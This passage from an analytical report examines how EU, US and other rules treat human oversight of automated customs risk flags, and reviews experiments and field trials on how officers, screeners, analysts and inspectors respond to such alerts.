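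Having an officer review a system's alerts does not change the system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that oversight is a duty that comes with being high-risk, not a way to avoid that classification. A supplier may cite the human role only as evidence that the system qualifies for an exemption because it does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people.

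Human review does matter in another part of the draft, which covers the Act's ban on using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The European Commission argues that customs systems that consider an importer's criminal record fall outside this ban because they also rely on verifiable facts about the goods and the importer's past, and because a person then decides whether a control is needed.

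The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The draft's opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

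The exemption is open to criticism because it depends on the purpose of the work rather than the harm it can cause. An administrative seizure can close a small firm just as a criminal one can. In the exemption's defence, *Recital 59* justifies strict rules for law enforcement by the imbalance of power and the risk of surveillance and arrest, and a parcel check rarely leads to arrest. Data protection law also still covers the people involved.

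The recital also does not cover tools that rate travellers. Annex III separately lists systems that competent authorities use to assess the security or migration risk of someone entering a member state. A customs service that scores both luggage and travellers may need to treat the two scores differently.

### The new customs code

The most important rules for goods will be in the new Union Customs Code, Regulation (EU) 2026/2108 of 16 September 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the version put forward for adoption three weeks earlier, divides the work between three bodies.

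The Commission may set common risk criteria and priorities. A new EU Customs Authority analyses risks across the Union and sends control recommendations to national services. The national services also do their own risk analysis, and under Article 58 they "take control decisions". The Authority can therefore recommend that officers in Rotterdam open a container, but the Dutch service decides whether they do.

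If the national service does not follow the recommendation, it must explain why to the Authority. Article 58 requires only "an explanation", but the preamble sets a stricter standard of "compelling reasons", under a principle of "comply or explain". The Commission still has to adopt a framework for how this will work. A staff shortage may be an acceptable reason, because the Authority must manage the number of recommendations when a customs office lacks the resources to follow them.

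A service must give the Authority reasons when it rejects a recommendation. It owes no reasons when it follows one, so agreeing is less work for an officer with a minute per case, whatever the file contains. But the Authority needs to know why officers reject its recommendations if it is to correct bad ones. Whether the duty encourages automation bias or improves the software could depend on whether the office has enough staff.

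The code has no equivalent of the individual review of passenger matches. Article 55 bases the choice of goods and people for checks "primarily on automated risk analysis". Software first produces a "risk signal", which corresponds to an alert. The finding that a risk is or is not present may then rest on "an automatic process or on further human assessment", so human assessment is optional.

Release needs even less human attention. According to the preamble, goods that customs has not selected for a control within a reasonable period should count as released. Customs can also rely on past violations instead of examining the goods. If it finds that an online seller has systematically broken the rules, that finding should count as evidence of non-compliance for at least six months, and customs should refuse to release anything the seller sends during that time.

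In compensation, the code requires customs services to record all risk signals, recommendations, control decisions and results, including those of random checks, in the central EU Customs Data Hub. The Commission must evaluate risk management every year and publish whatever is not sensitive. These records could show how many violations the software misses, but only if services carry out enough random checks. The code provides for such checks but sets no minimum number.

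| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2026 | The code enters into force, and the Commission can start adopting detailed rules |
| September 2027 | Most provisions apply, and the old code lapses |
| 1 July 2028 | Provisions on the EU Customs Authority's work and on online sales apply, and online sellers start using the Data Hub |
| 1 March 2031 | Other traders may use the Data Hub |
| 1 March 2034 | All traders must use it |

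The duty to explain seems to apply from July 2028, since the preamble sets that date for provisions that refer to the Authority. Until then, the Commission may do the Authority's risk management itself.

### Human review as an exemption in the United States

In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor high-impact tools, train the people who use them and offer affected people a way to appeal. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the customs and border service, has declined to put some of its tools in this class on the ground that staff review the output before anyone acts, which would make the officer's judgement the principal basis for the decision.

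Critics reply that this assumes, without proof, that the review changes decisions. The memorandum partly supports them, since a use can be high-impact under it whether or not a human oversees the decision. Review also comes late, because a traveller whom software picks out of a queue for questioning has lost time and privacy before the officer reaches any conclusion.

The American test is reasonable in principle. It is based on how much the output influences the decision, similar to the Court of Justice's approach in *SCHUFA*, and it could cover an administrative tool that the AI Act exempts. But agencies should apply it using data. An agency that claims its officers' judgment is the principal basis for its decisions should be able to show how often they depart from the software, and how often they are right to do so. Without such figures, simply having a reviewer exempts the agency from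 the safeguards that would have tested the reviewer's work.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan School of Information is a sharp critic of such rules. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

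Green first argues that the available evidence suggests people are poor at the oversight these policies assign them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Green then argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it does harm, because the requirement reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed tool that it could not have defended on the tool's merits. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

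Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency rather than letting software decide alone. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The first step is easier to dispute than the second, because poor oversight may still be much better than none. In the earlier customs example, an officer who was right nine times in ten spared 4,455 honest traders a needless hold. Officers can also make their own enquiries, which participants in many experiments cannot. But an agency would have to show that its officers do this, so Green's demand for evidence still stands.

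In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court ruled out self-learning systems because they would make the required human review pointless. The duty to review therefore limited which software the authorities could use, rather than legitimising whatever they already had. An oversight rule can restrict a tool in this way if a court or regulator is willing to conclude that nobody can oversee it.

This reply works only where the rule has consequences. The passenger directive, as the Court reads it, requires criteria and records that a judge can examine. The American exemption comes close to what Green describes, since naming a reviewer is enough to avoid further scrutiny. The AI Act falls between the two. It does not let a supplier escape the high-risk class by adding a human, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether officers using the system catch its mistakes.

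### Who answers for a wrongful search or seizure

A false alert does not by itself make a search unlawful. Under Article 63 of the new customs code, services may carry out any control they consider necessary, including random ones. In American law, too, officers need no suspicion for a routine search at the border. Courts therefore rarely compensate people who were searched because of a false alert, unless the selection was discriminatory or the search unusually intrusive. A seizure normally needs a legal ground, so the quality of the alert can matter more there.

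In Europe, the person harmed usually claims against the state. Under Article 34 of Germany's constitution, liability for an official's breach of duty passes to the public body, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Italy's constitution makes officials directly liable and extends their civil liability to the state. People can also claim compensation from the agency for unlawful use of their personal data, but they must show actual damage.

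The new customs code makes it harder for an agency to blame the system. Under the preamble in the Council of the European Union's text, a measure counts as the national authority's own even if the authority was involved only through electronic communication via the Data Hub, "as if" the Hub had acted on its behalf. A national service would therefore find it hard to defend a seizure by arguing that the EU had recommended it.

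American claimants face more obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, excludes most claims about goods that customs or other law enforcement officers detain, though it allows some claims about property seized for forfeiture. An officer who seizes goods is also protected from liability if a court certifies that there was reasonable cause for the seizure. Whether an unread alert amounts to reasonable cause ought to depend on how often such alerts are right, and the agency holds that information.

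Officers may still bear much of the blame inside the agency. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Officers have a reason to agree with an alert even when they doubt it, because releasing a flagged container that turns out to hold drugs puts them on record as having overruled the software, while holding an innocent one means they only followed it.

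Traders will find it hardest to get compensation from the software's supplier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, destroyed data and damage to property, but not for property used only for professional purposes or for a trader's lost orders. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. Supervisors will be able to fine suppliers of high-risk systems who breach the AI Act, but the trader receives none of that money, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. The agency may recover some money from the supplier under its contract, unless it wrote the software itself, as Brazilian customs did.

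The most common harm is a needless inspection. Under Article 65 of the new code, the importer or exporter bears the cost of transporting, unpacking and handling the goods for examination, and the article makes no exception for goods that turn out to be lawful.

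## Controlled experiments on how people treat automated flags

Rules on human oversight rely on officers to notice when an alert is wrong, but an agency's own records rarely show whether they do. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, choose which software errors each person sees, and can compare people who had the software with people who did not. Experiments are less realistic, however. The participants were cadets, police officers, airport screeners, security analysts and bank staff, and none of them risked releasing a real shipment of drugs.

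### Do people follow wrong advice?

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

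On the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a picture guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

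Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and followed wrong advice in 4%. The 44% probably greatly overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right, so that correct advice gave no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. The advice was also wrong half the time by design, so it was no better than chance.

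The experiment cannot show what people miss when software raises no alert, because participants always answered before they saw the advice. Unlike the participants, customs officers often see the flag before they open the file, so they may have no first opinion to defend.

Police officers seem to judge advice partly by whether they already agree with it. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers up to three short scenarios in which they had to help seal off the area around a crime. A mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Interviews with other officers had shown which location police would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, they would favour the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars.

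Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched normal police judgement, and at 4.7 to 5.0 when it did not. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Because the robbery was fictional, there was no correct answer about where the robbers had gone, so the experiment cannot show whether officers were right to prefer recommendations that matched their usual judgement. The preference is good judgement if police experience is sound, but if that experience is out of date, the preference will make it harder to correct with software.

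*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The results count against a special deference to computers, but they don't show whether people give too much weight to predictions from any source, which would do the same harm to a wrongly flagged importer.

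### Alarms on X-ray images

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images, as customs officers do when they scan parcels and luggage. Some airports use software that draws a frame around any part of an image that may contain explosives. The screener then decides whether to clear the bag or send it for a search.

False alarms can make screeners ignore true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In an experiment with 122 professional screeners, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* varied how often software that flags bags was right. In the condition where the software raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bombs that were hard to see.

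By the reasoning in the earlier customs example, ignoring these alarms was a mistake, because a 30% chance of a bomb easily justifies opening a bag even if the screener sees nothing suspicious in the image. In the customs example, only 14% of alerts were correct, so officers would have even more reason to grow tired of them. But those officers could also make enquiries, and in laboratory tests the cry-wolf effect shrinks sharply when people can check whether an alarm is valid. How much this helps depends on what other work they have to do at the same time.

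An alarm can also flag a bag that does contain a threat but mark the wrong object in it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such alarms on professional screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, and included 99 screeners in the analysis. Each had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives. The software was designed to find only bombs, and it marked 48 of the 64 in the test. It also raised 32 wrong alarms. One group saw all of these on harmless bags, while another saw them all on bags that contained a gun or a knife, with the frame around something else.

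Screeners missed more knives when the software marked the wrong spot, even though the researchers had warned them that this could happen and given them 66 practice images with feedback. In the group where every wrong alarm was of this kind, all 80 flagged bags contained something prohibited, so a screener who sent every flagged bag for a search would have made no mistakes on them. Examining the marked area closely, as a careful reviewer should, could therefore lead to a worse result than following the alarm blindly.

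Huegli and colleagues suggest sending flagged bags straight to a search, or giving screeners clear instructions. The customs equivalent is an alert about the tariff code on a container with hidden cigarettes. An officer may confirm that the code is correct and then release the container.

A separate error, overlooking an item in an image the software has not marked, becomes more likely when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Gelernter, a researcher quoted in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*, attributes such misses to the brain's need for efficiency, saying that someone who has watched a lot of law-abiding behaviour may keep seeing it after the behaviour changes.

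Training does not stop screeners from missing more threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 American screeners who had just finished their training. The screeners detected threats better when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. Feedback may explain part of the difference, because the screeners received it only while threats were common. Huegli and colleagues put a prohibited item in 24% of their images, far more than a screener meets at work, so their participants probably missed a smaller share of these items than they would on an ordinary shift.

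Better software makes violations rarer among the cases it doesn't flag, and the effect of rarity may make it harder for officers to stay alert to them. In the customs example, only about one unflagged declaration in 470 was fraudulent.

### A trial of phishing triage

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Large companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and security analysts sort the reported emails, most of which are harmless. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how Microsoft's software for sorting these emails affects the analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was assessing its own product.

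The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order and had no AI software. The 56 in the informed group saw the software's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The 59 in the uninformed group saw the emails in the same order as the informed group, but nobody told them that AI was involved or showed them the verdicts.

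The software had made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected, so Bono added two errors to each queue by marking one harmless email as malicious and one malicious email as harmless. The informed analysts knew that about 80% of the malicious verdicts and 95% of the harmless verdicts were correct.

| Software's verdict | Informed analysts who judged the email wrongly | Control group, who saw no verdict |
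|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. The 54% figure for false alarms is weak evidence that analysts obey them, because the emails themselves looked suspicious and 48% of the control group condemned them without any prompting. False all-clears did much more harm. Analysts without software caught 83% of these malicious emails, while those who had seen the all-clear caught only 54%.

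Over a whole queue, these rates mean about four mistakes for an informed analyst and eight for one in the control group. Both caught about four of the five malicious emails. The informed analysts did better because they wrongly judged about three harmless emails to be malicious, compared with seven in the control group. Their willingness to accept an all-clear therefore explains most of the software's benefit and also its most serious harm.

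They were not significantly faster, taking about 50 minutes for the queue compared with 57. (The paper gives its times in seconds, but the totals only make sense in minutes.) But they spent longer on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9.

The trial's headline result is that analysts with the software find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure as if analysts in the trial had read only the emails that the software flagged, as they do with the actual product. He also assumed that the software made no mistakes and that 12% of emails were malicious. If 20% were malicious and the software had the error rates of the trial, the gain would be about threefold.

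Bono argues that reading the cleared emails adds little, since analysts mostly agree with the software. Yet the informed analysts caught just over half of the malicious emails that the software had wrongly cleared. At the trial's error rates, leaving the cleared emails unread would reduce the share of malicious emails caught from about 81% to 70% and save more than half an hour per queue. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm a missed email does.

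The decision to read only flagged emails seems to have mattered more for speed than knowing about the AI. By comparing the informed and uninformed groups, Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to that decision and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. The paper does not break down the uninformed group's mistakes in the same way, so it cannot show how much the content of the false all-clears misled people and how much the late position of those emails in the queue did.

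A customs targeting desk also has a long queue, little time and mostly lawful cases, but its work differs greatly from the trial's. Employees had already picked out the trial's emails as suspicious, whereas a declaration arrives because someone is importing goods. An analyst has most of the evidence in a folder, but a customs officer may have to open a container to check a declaration. Wrongly treating a newsletter as malicious does almost no harm, and the trial's scoring reflected this by awarding four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless one. A customs officer who gave false alarms so little weight would delay many honest traders.

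### Do reviewers remove discrimination?

Supporters of human oversight often hope that a reviewer will notice when software treats a group unfairly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this hope by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers first asked 528 other people to add up numbers and to decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people as applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicant had performed in the earlier tasks.

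One group of professionals decided alone. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias looks weak, since awareness of a related risk made no measurable difference here.

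The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when it clearly graded one applicant above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, yet the software's bias still affected their choices. Both can happen because a small effect in the same direction across thousands of decisions is enough to change how a whole group fares.

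Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred one gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, to the same degree with or without AI. In interviews with 13 of the professionals afterwards, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

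Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment also tended to reproduce the bias in AI suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and club memberships hinted at their race.

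Reviewers may also accept fair advice more readily about some people than others, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. In their second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

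The civil servants in their third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the pattern can change, though one survey cannot show how long the change lasts.

In customs, selective adherence would mean that two travellers with the same risk score face different chances of being searched. The agency could therefore discriminate even if it tested its software and found no bias. However, reviewers in these experiments could not gather new facts, which might show that an unfair suspicion was baseless.

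### Why the results differ

Reviewers behaved differently partly because the software was wrong to very different degrees.

| Participants | How often the software was wrong | Most notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets identifying aircraft | Half of its advice | Few followed wrong advice |
| Analysts sorting emails | 2 of 25 verdicts | Many missed threats the software had cleared |
| Screeners with frequent false alarms | 70% of its alarms | Many ignored true alarms on hard targets |
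| Screeners with misplaced alarms | 40% of its alarms | More missed knives elsewhere in the bag |

People tend to ignore automated output when it is usually wrong and to stop checking it when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the customs example, most alerts are false and most unflagged declarations are lawful, so an officer could learn to distrust the alerts and assume that any unflagged declaration is lawful.

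Effort and skill also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from an online marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks. Three of the nine also did, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. The set of studies is small, but it suggests that results from online workers exaggerate how easily software misleads a trained officer.

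Similar-sounding measures of reliance can also mean different things. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, reports that participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in 7% of cases, while judges in a trial of a risk tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time. This does not necessarily mean the judges were ten times as compliant, because the first figure counts only changes of mind and the second includes cases in which the judge would have reached the same decision anyway. To measure the software's influence, researchers need either people's answers before they see its advice, as with the cadets, or a control group, as in the phishing trial.

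Most of these experiments lasted no more than an hour or two, whereas officers use the same system for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows mathematically how this difference can bias the results. In one of its models, people agree with the software more often the more times they have used it. If an experiment shows them its advice on a random half of their cases, they develop less of this habit than officers who see advice on every case, so the experiment underestimates the software's effect, and the error grows as the experiment gets longer. In another model, people rely on the software less each time they see it give a wrong recommendation. This requires them to find out that it was wrong, and a customs officer who releases a flagged consignment without opening it doesn't find out whether the flag was wrong.

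*AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a study listed by the College of Policing, was recruiting investigators and fraud risk analysts in July 2026. It may provide evidence on people whose work is closer to financial policing.

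## Field trials with customs and tax inspectors

Field trials change what working inspectors see and then follow what happens to real consignments and tax bills. They capture two influences that laboratory experiments miss. An importer who stands to save thousands of dollars in duty may well offer an inspector money to ignore good advice, and inspectors know things about local firms that no experimenter can put into a test file. Field trials are rare, and they deal with unpaid tax more than with drugs or weapons. The most detailed one in customs took place in Madagascar.

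### Advice on prices in Madagascar

Customs collects almost half of Madagascar's tax revenue, and most of it comes through Toamasina, a port with about 16 inspectors. The most common fraud at the port is declaring goods below their true value. Opening the container rarely exposes this, because the goods look the same whatever the invoice says. World trade rules also require customs to presume that the invoice is correct. In a survey before the trial, only 38% of inspectors said they knew which firms were likely to cheat.

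GasyNet, a public-private partnership that analyses risk for customs, scores every declaration. For about 6% of them it also issues valuation advice, a documented report on what each item should have cost. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) measured what inspectors did with this advice between January 2016 and October 2018.

The effect of GasyNet's advice is hard to measure because the system gives advice on declarations that already look suspicious, and inspectors would find more fraud in those anyway. But even among declarations with the same risk score, the share with advice varied between ports and months, so two equally risky shipments could have different chances of getting advice. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable. It works like a partial lottery if the share affects inspectors only through the advice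 itself. That would be untrue if, for example, inspectors were also busier in the months with more advice, but adjusting for their workload barely changed the results.

By this method, valuation advice raised the share of declarations in which inspectors recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points. Without advice, they recorded fraud in 3.2% of declarations. The tax collected rose by 5.2%, or about 441 dollars on an average declaration, while the advice cost about 250 dollars. Clearance took more than twice as long.

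Supervision may explain part of this effect. Customs closely monitored how inspectors handled declarations with valuation advice, and the share they found fraudulent counted toward their performance assessments.

The second design was a randomised trial that ran for 14 weeks from October 2018. Customs has its own risk management unit, which is supposed to send inspectors comments on each declaration. Before the trial, it often sent none or copied GasyNet's. During the trial, GasyNet randomly picked 24 high-risk declarations each working day, and the unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them, ideally with a suitable price, similar past shipments and instructions on what to check. For a separate random set of declarations, inspectors received a message that auditors would later evaluate how they had handled the declaration.

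The main analysis covers declarations without valuation advice. Of these, 992 were in the group for detailed comments, 196 carried the monitoring message and 4,733 had neither.

| What the inspector received | Scanning | Fraud recorded | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation advice | Up 10 to 13 points | Up 21.7 points | Up 5.2% |
| Detailed comments, all | Up 10.6 points | Up 3.1 points | Up 1% |
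| Comments without exact references | Up by a similar amount | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitoring message | Up | No clear change | No clear change |

(The paper gives two figures for scanning after valuation advice, 10.3 and 13.2 points.)

The share of declarations in which inspectors recorded fraud rose by 3.1 percentage points, roughly doubling. All of the increase came from comments that named a price, a weight or an earlier shipment. Vaguer comments led inspectors to scan just as many containers and hold the goods about as long, which delayed honest traders without uncovering any more fraud.

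The unit may have quoted figures mainly when the undervaluation was obvious, which would exaggerate the figures' benefit. To check this, Chalendard and colleagues used differences between the unit's three teams, some of which gave figures more often than others, and found similar results. A figure should also help in practice because an inspector needs grounds to reject an invoice. An importer has to answer the argument that "similar shoes came in at 9 dollars a pair last month", but an alert that only says "check the value" gives the inspector no such argument.

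### Monitoring without information

Inspectors scanned more containers when they learned from the monitoring message that auditors would review a case, but they did not record more fraud. Auditors can easily verify that a scan took place, but not how carefully the inspector looked at the image.

This doesn't show that monitoring is useless. Customs announced no penalties with the monitoring, and only 6% of inspectors believed that customs punished unethical behaviour. The trial also followed long strikes and overlapped with a general election, so inspectors may have expected that their bosses would soon be gone. The director general did lose the post afterwards. With only 196 tagged declarations, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

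The message also gave auditors no standard for judging the inspector. An inspector who scans a container and accepts the invoice has followed the procedure, but would have to justify accepting half the price if the file quoted one. Chalendard and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't fully separate the effects of information and monitoring, because a comment with a price both informs the inspector and makes the decision easier to audit. The two may work much better together than monitoring did alone.

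### When ignoring an alert pays

Inspectors in Madagascar responded less to valuation advice when more money was at stake. Chalendard and colleagues classed a declaration as high-stakes if the tax due at the advised value exceeded $10,000. When importers had declared about half the advised value, inspectors raised the value by about 22% on lower-stakes declarations but only 10% on high-stakes ones. They were also less likely to record fraud on heavily undervalued high-stakes declarations, and cleared them faster.

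An honest inspector with limited time would instead concentrate on the largest sums. Bribery is an obvious explanation. Inspectors receive between 5% and 20% of the fines they impose, so an importer facing a fine of 10,000 dollars can offer a little over 2,000 and exceed the inspector's share. Inspectors' salary was about 11,000 dollars a year, but a very senior civil servant told the researchers that some took more than 200,000 dollars in informal payments.

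There are more innocent explanations. The advised value may be wrong, and inspectors might reasonably doubt a price several times the invoice. But they should then doubt it for small shipments too, and clearance should take longer. Fear is harder to rule out, since 31% of inspectors said that traders threatened them regularly, and traders with more to lose may threaten more. The result for the state is the same, but a frightened inspector needs protection more than punishment.

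The inspectors often responded to the advice by recording fraud but raising the value by much less than advised. Importers declared values about 37% below the advised ones, and the advice led inspectors to raise them by only about 5% on average. Since customs judged inspectors partly by how often they found fraud in these declarations, a small correction improved an inspector's record and left the importer with most of the savings. Chalendard and colleagues call this box-ticking. A head office that looked only at how often inspectors acted on alerts would have wrongly concluded that they took the alerts seriously.

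Corruption therefore makes overrides harder to interpret, since an inspector who releases flagged goods for a bribe may leave the same record as one who releases them because the alert is wrong. An accurate alert can also help a corrupt inspector by showing how much the importer has to lose, and so how large a bribe to demand. The researchers could not measure extortion, but in interviews traders complained that a few inspectors had used the trial to demand extra bribes. The practice does not seem to have spread.

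Another weakness of the trial, shared by most studies of enforcement, is that it measures fraud by what inspectors chose to record. If better information led an inspector to discover a fraud and he took a bribe not to report it, the consignment would appear in the data as free of fraud.

### Separating the software from the officer in Pakistan

How much fraud officers record depends on how much there is and how hard they look. In a hypothetical example, software flags 1,000 of 2,000 declarations at random, and each half contains 100 fraudulent declarations. Officers examine the flagged half carefully and find 80 of the frauds, but hurry through the other half and find 40. The records then show twice as much fraud among flagged declarations, even though the flags did not predict fraud.

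A trial in Pakistan aims to avoid this confusion. The Federal Board of Revenue, which runs tax and customs, is deciding whether to buy new risk software. According to the International Growth Centre's project page, *Introducing anonymity and third-party information to combat customs tax evasion in Pakistan*, the board loses over 600 billion rupees a year to under-invoicing, partly because its current system assigns clearance channels poorly. The new software flags suspicious values, tariff codes and countries of origin, and estimates how much tax is missing.

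*Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes two separate random assignments. The first sends about 8,400 declarations to the red channel for full inspection, including some that the present system would have released. The inspecting officer does not see which channel the present system originally assigned. The second gives 48 of 96 officers access to the new system's flags and estimates, while the other 48 work as before.

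To measure accuracy, the researchers use only the fully inspected declarations that went to officers who know neither the original channel nor the new system's prediction, so neither system can influence how hard the officers look. The researchers then check which system had predicted the cases with substantial missing tax, meaning more than 2% of the declared tax and more than 100,000 rupees. Because the sample includes declarations that would normally get no inspection, the researchers can find frauds that a system missed as well as false positives.

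Best and colleagues measure the effect on officers by comparing those who have access to the new screen with those who don't. Both groups handle similar declarations and must carry out the same checks on the fully inspected ones. If the officers with access recover more tax on those declarations, the information itself must have helped. Best and colleagues also plan to record whether each officer opened the screen, since some will probably never look at it.

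The distinction matters to the board because the two results could differ. Accurate software is a poor purchase if officers ignore it, and changing how they work may be the better response. Less accurate software could still be useful if it gives officers a price they can quote to an importer. A before-and-after comparison of revenue would not show which of these the board had bought.

Even this design depends on honest and competent inspection. If an officer misses a fraud or takes a bribe to overlook it, the software's correct flag counts as a false positive. This may happen most often in the largest cases, judging by Madagascar. The forced inspections may also understate how flags affect officers in normal work, because an officer who has to inspect a consignment fully has less need of a flag to draw attention to it than one who is choosing where to look. The plan therefore includes a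 weekly comparison of how much tax each officer recovers from ordinary declarations.

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Who should choose tax audits?

A tax audit takes much longer than a check on a declaration, so an office can carry out few of them and has to choose its targets well. In Senegal, inspectors have traditionally chosen them. Bachas (2018) wrote in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that this discretion lets inspectors use information about a firm that isn't in any database, but also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

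Senegal's tax administration tested algorithmic selection in its regular audit programme. Inspectors selected half of the year's audits, and an algorithm selected the other half using a transparent risk score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports in its current abstract that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors', detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, which removes one of the main arguments for taking the choice away from inspectors.

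The estimate of evasion has changed considerably between versions. An early abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the algorithm's and the inspectors' audits detected similar amounts of evasion, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less staff. A later abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the gaps at 18 points and 89%, so the algorithm's audits detected about a ninth as much evasion as the inspectors' audits. The latest revision raises that share to just over half.

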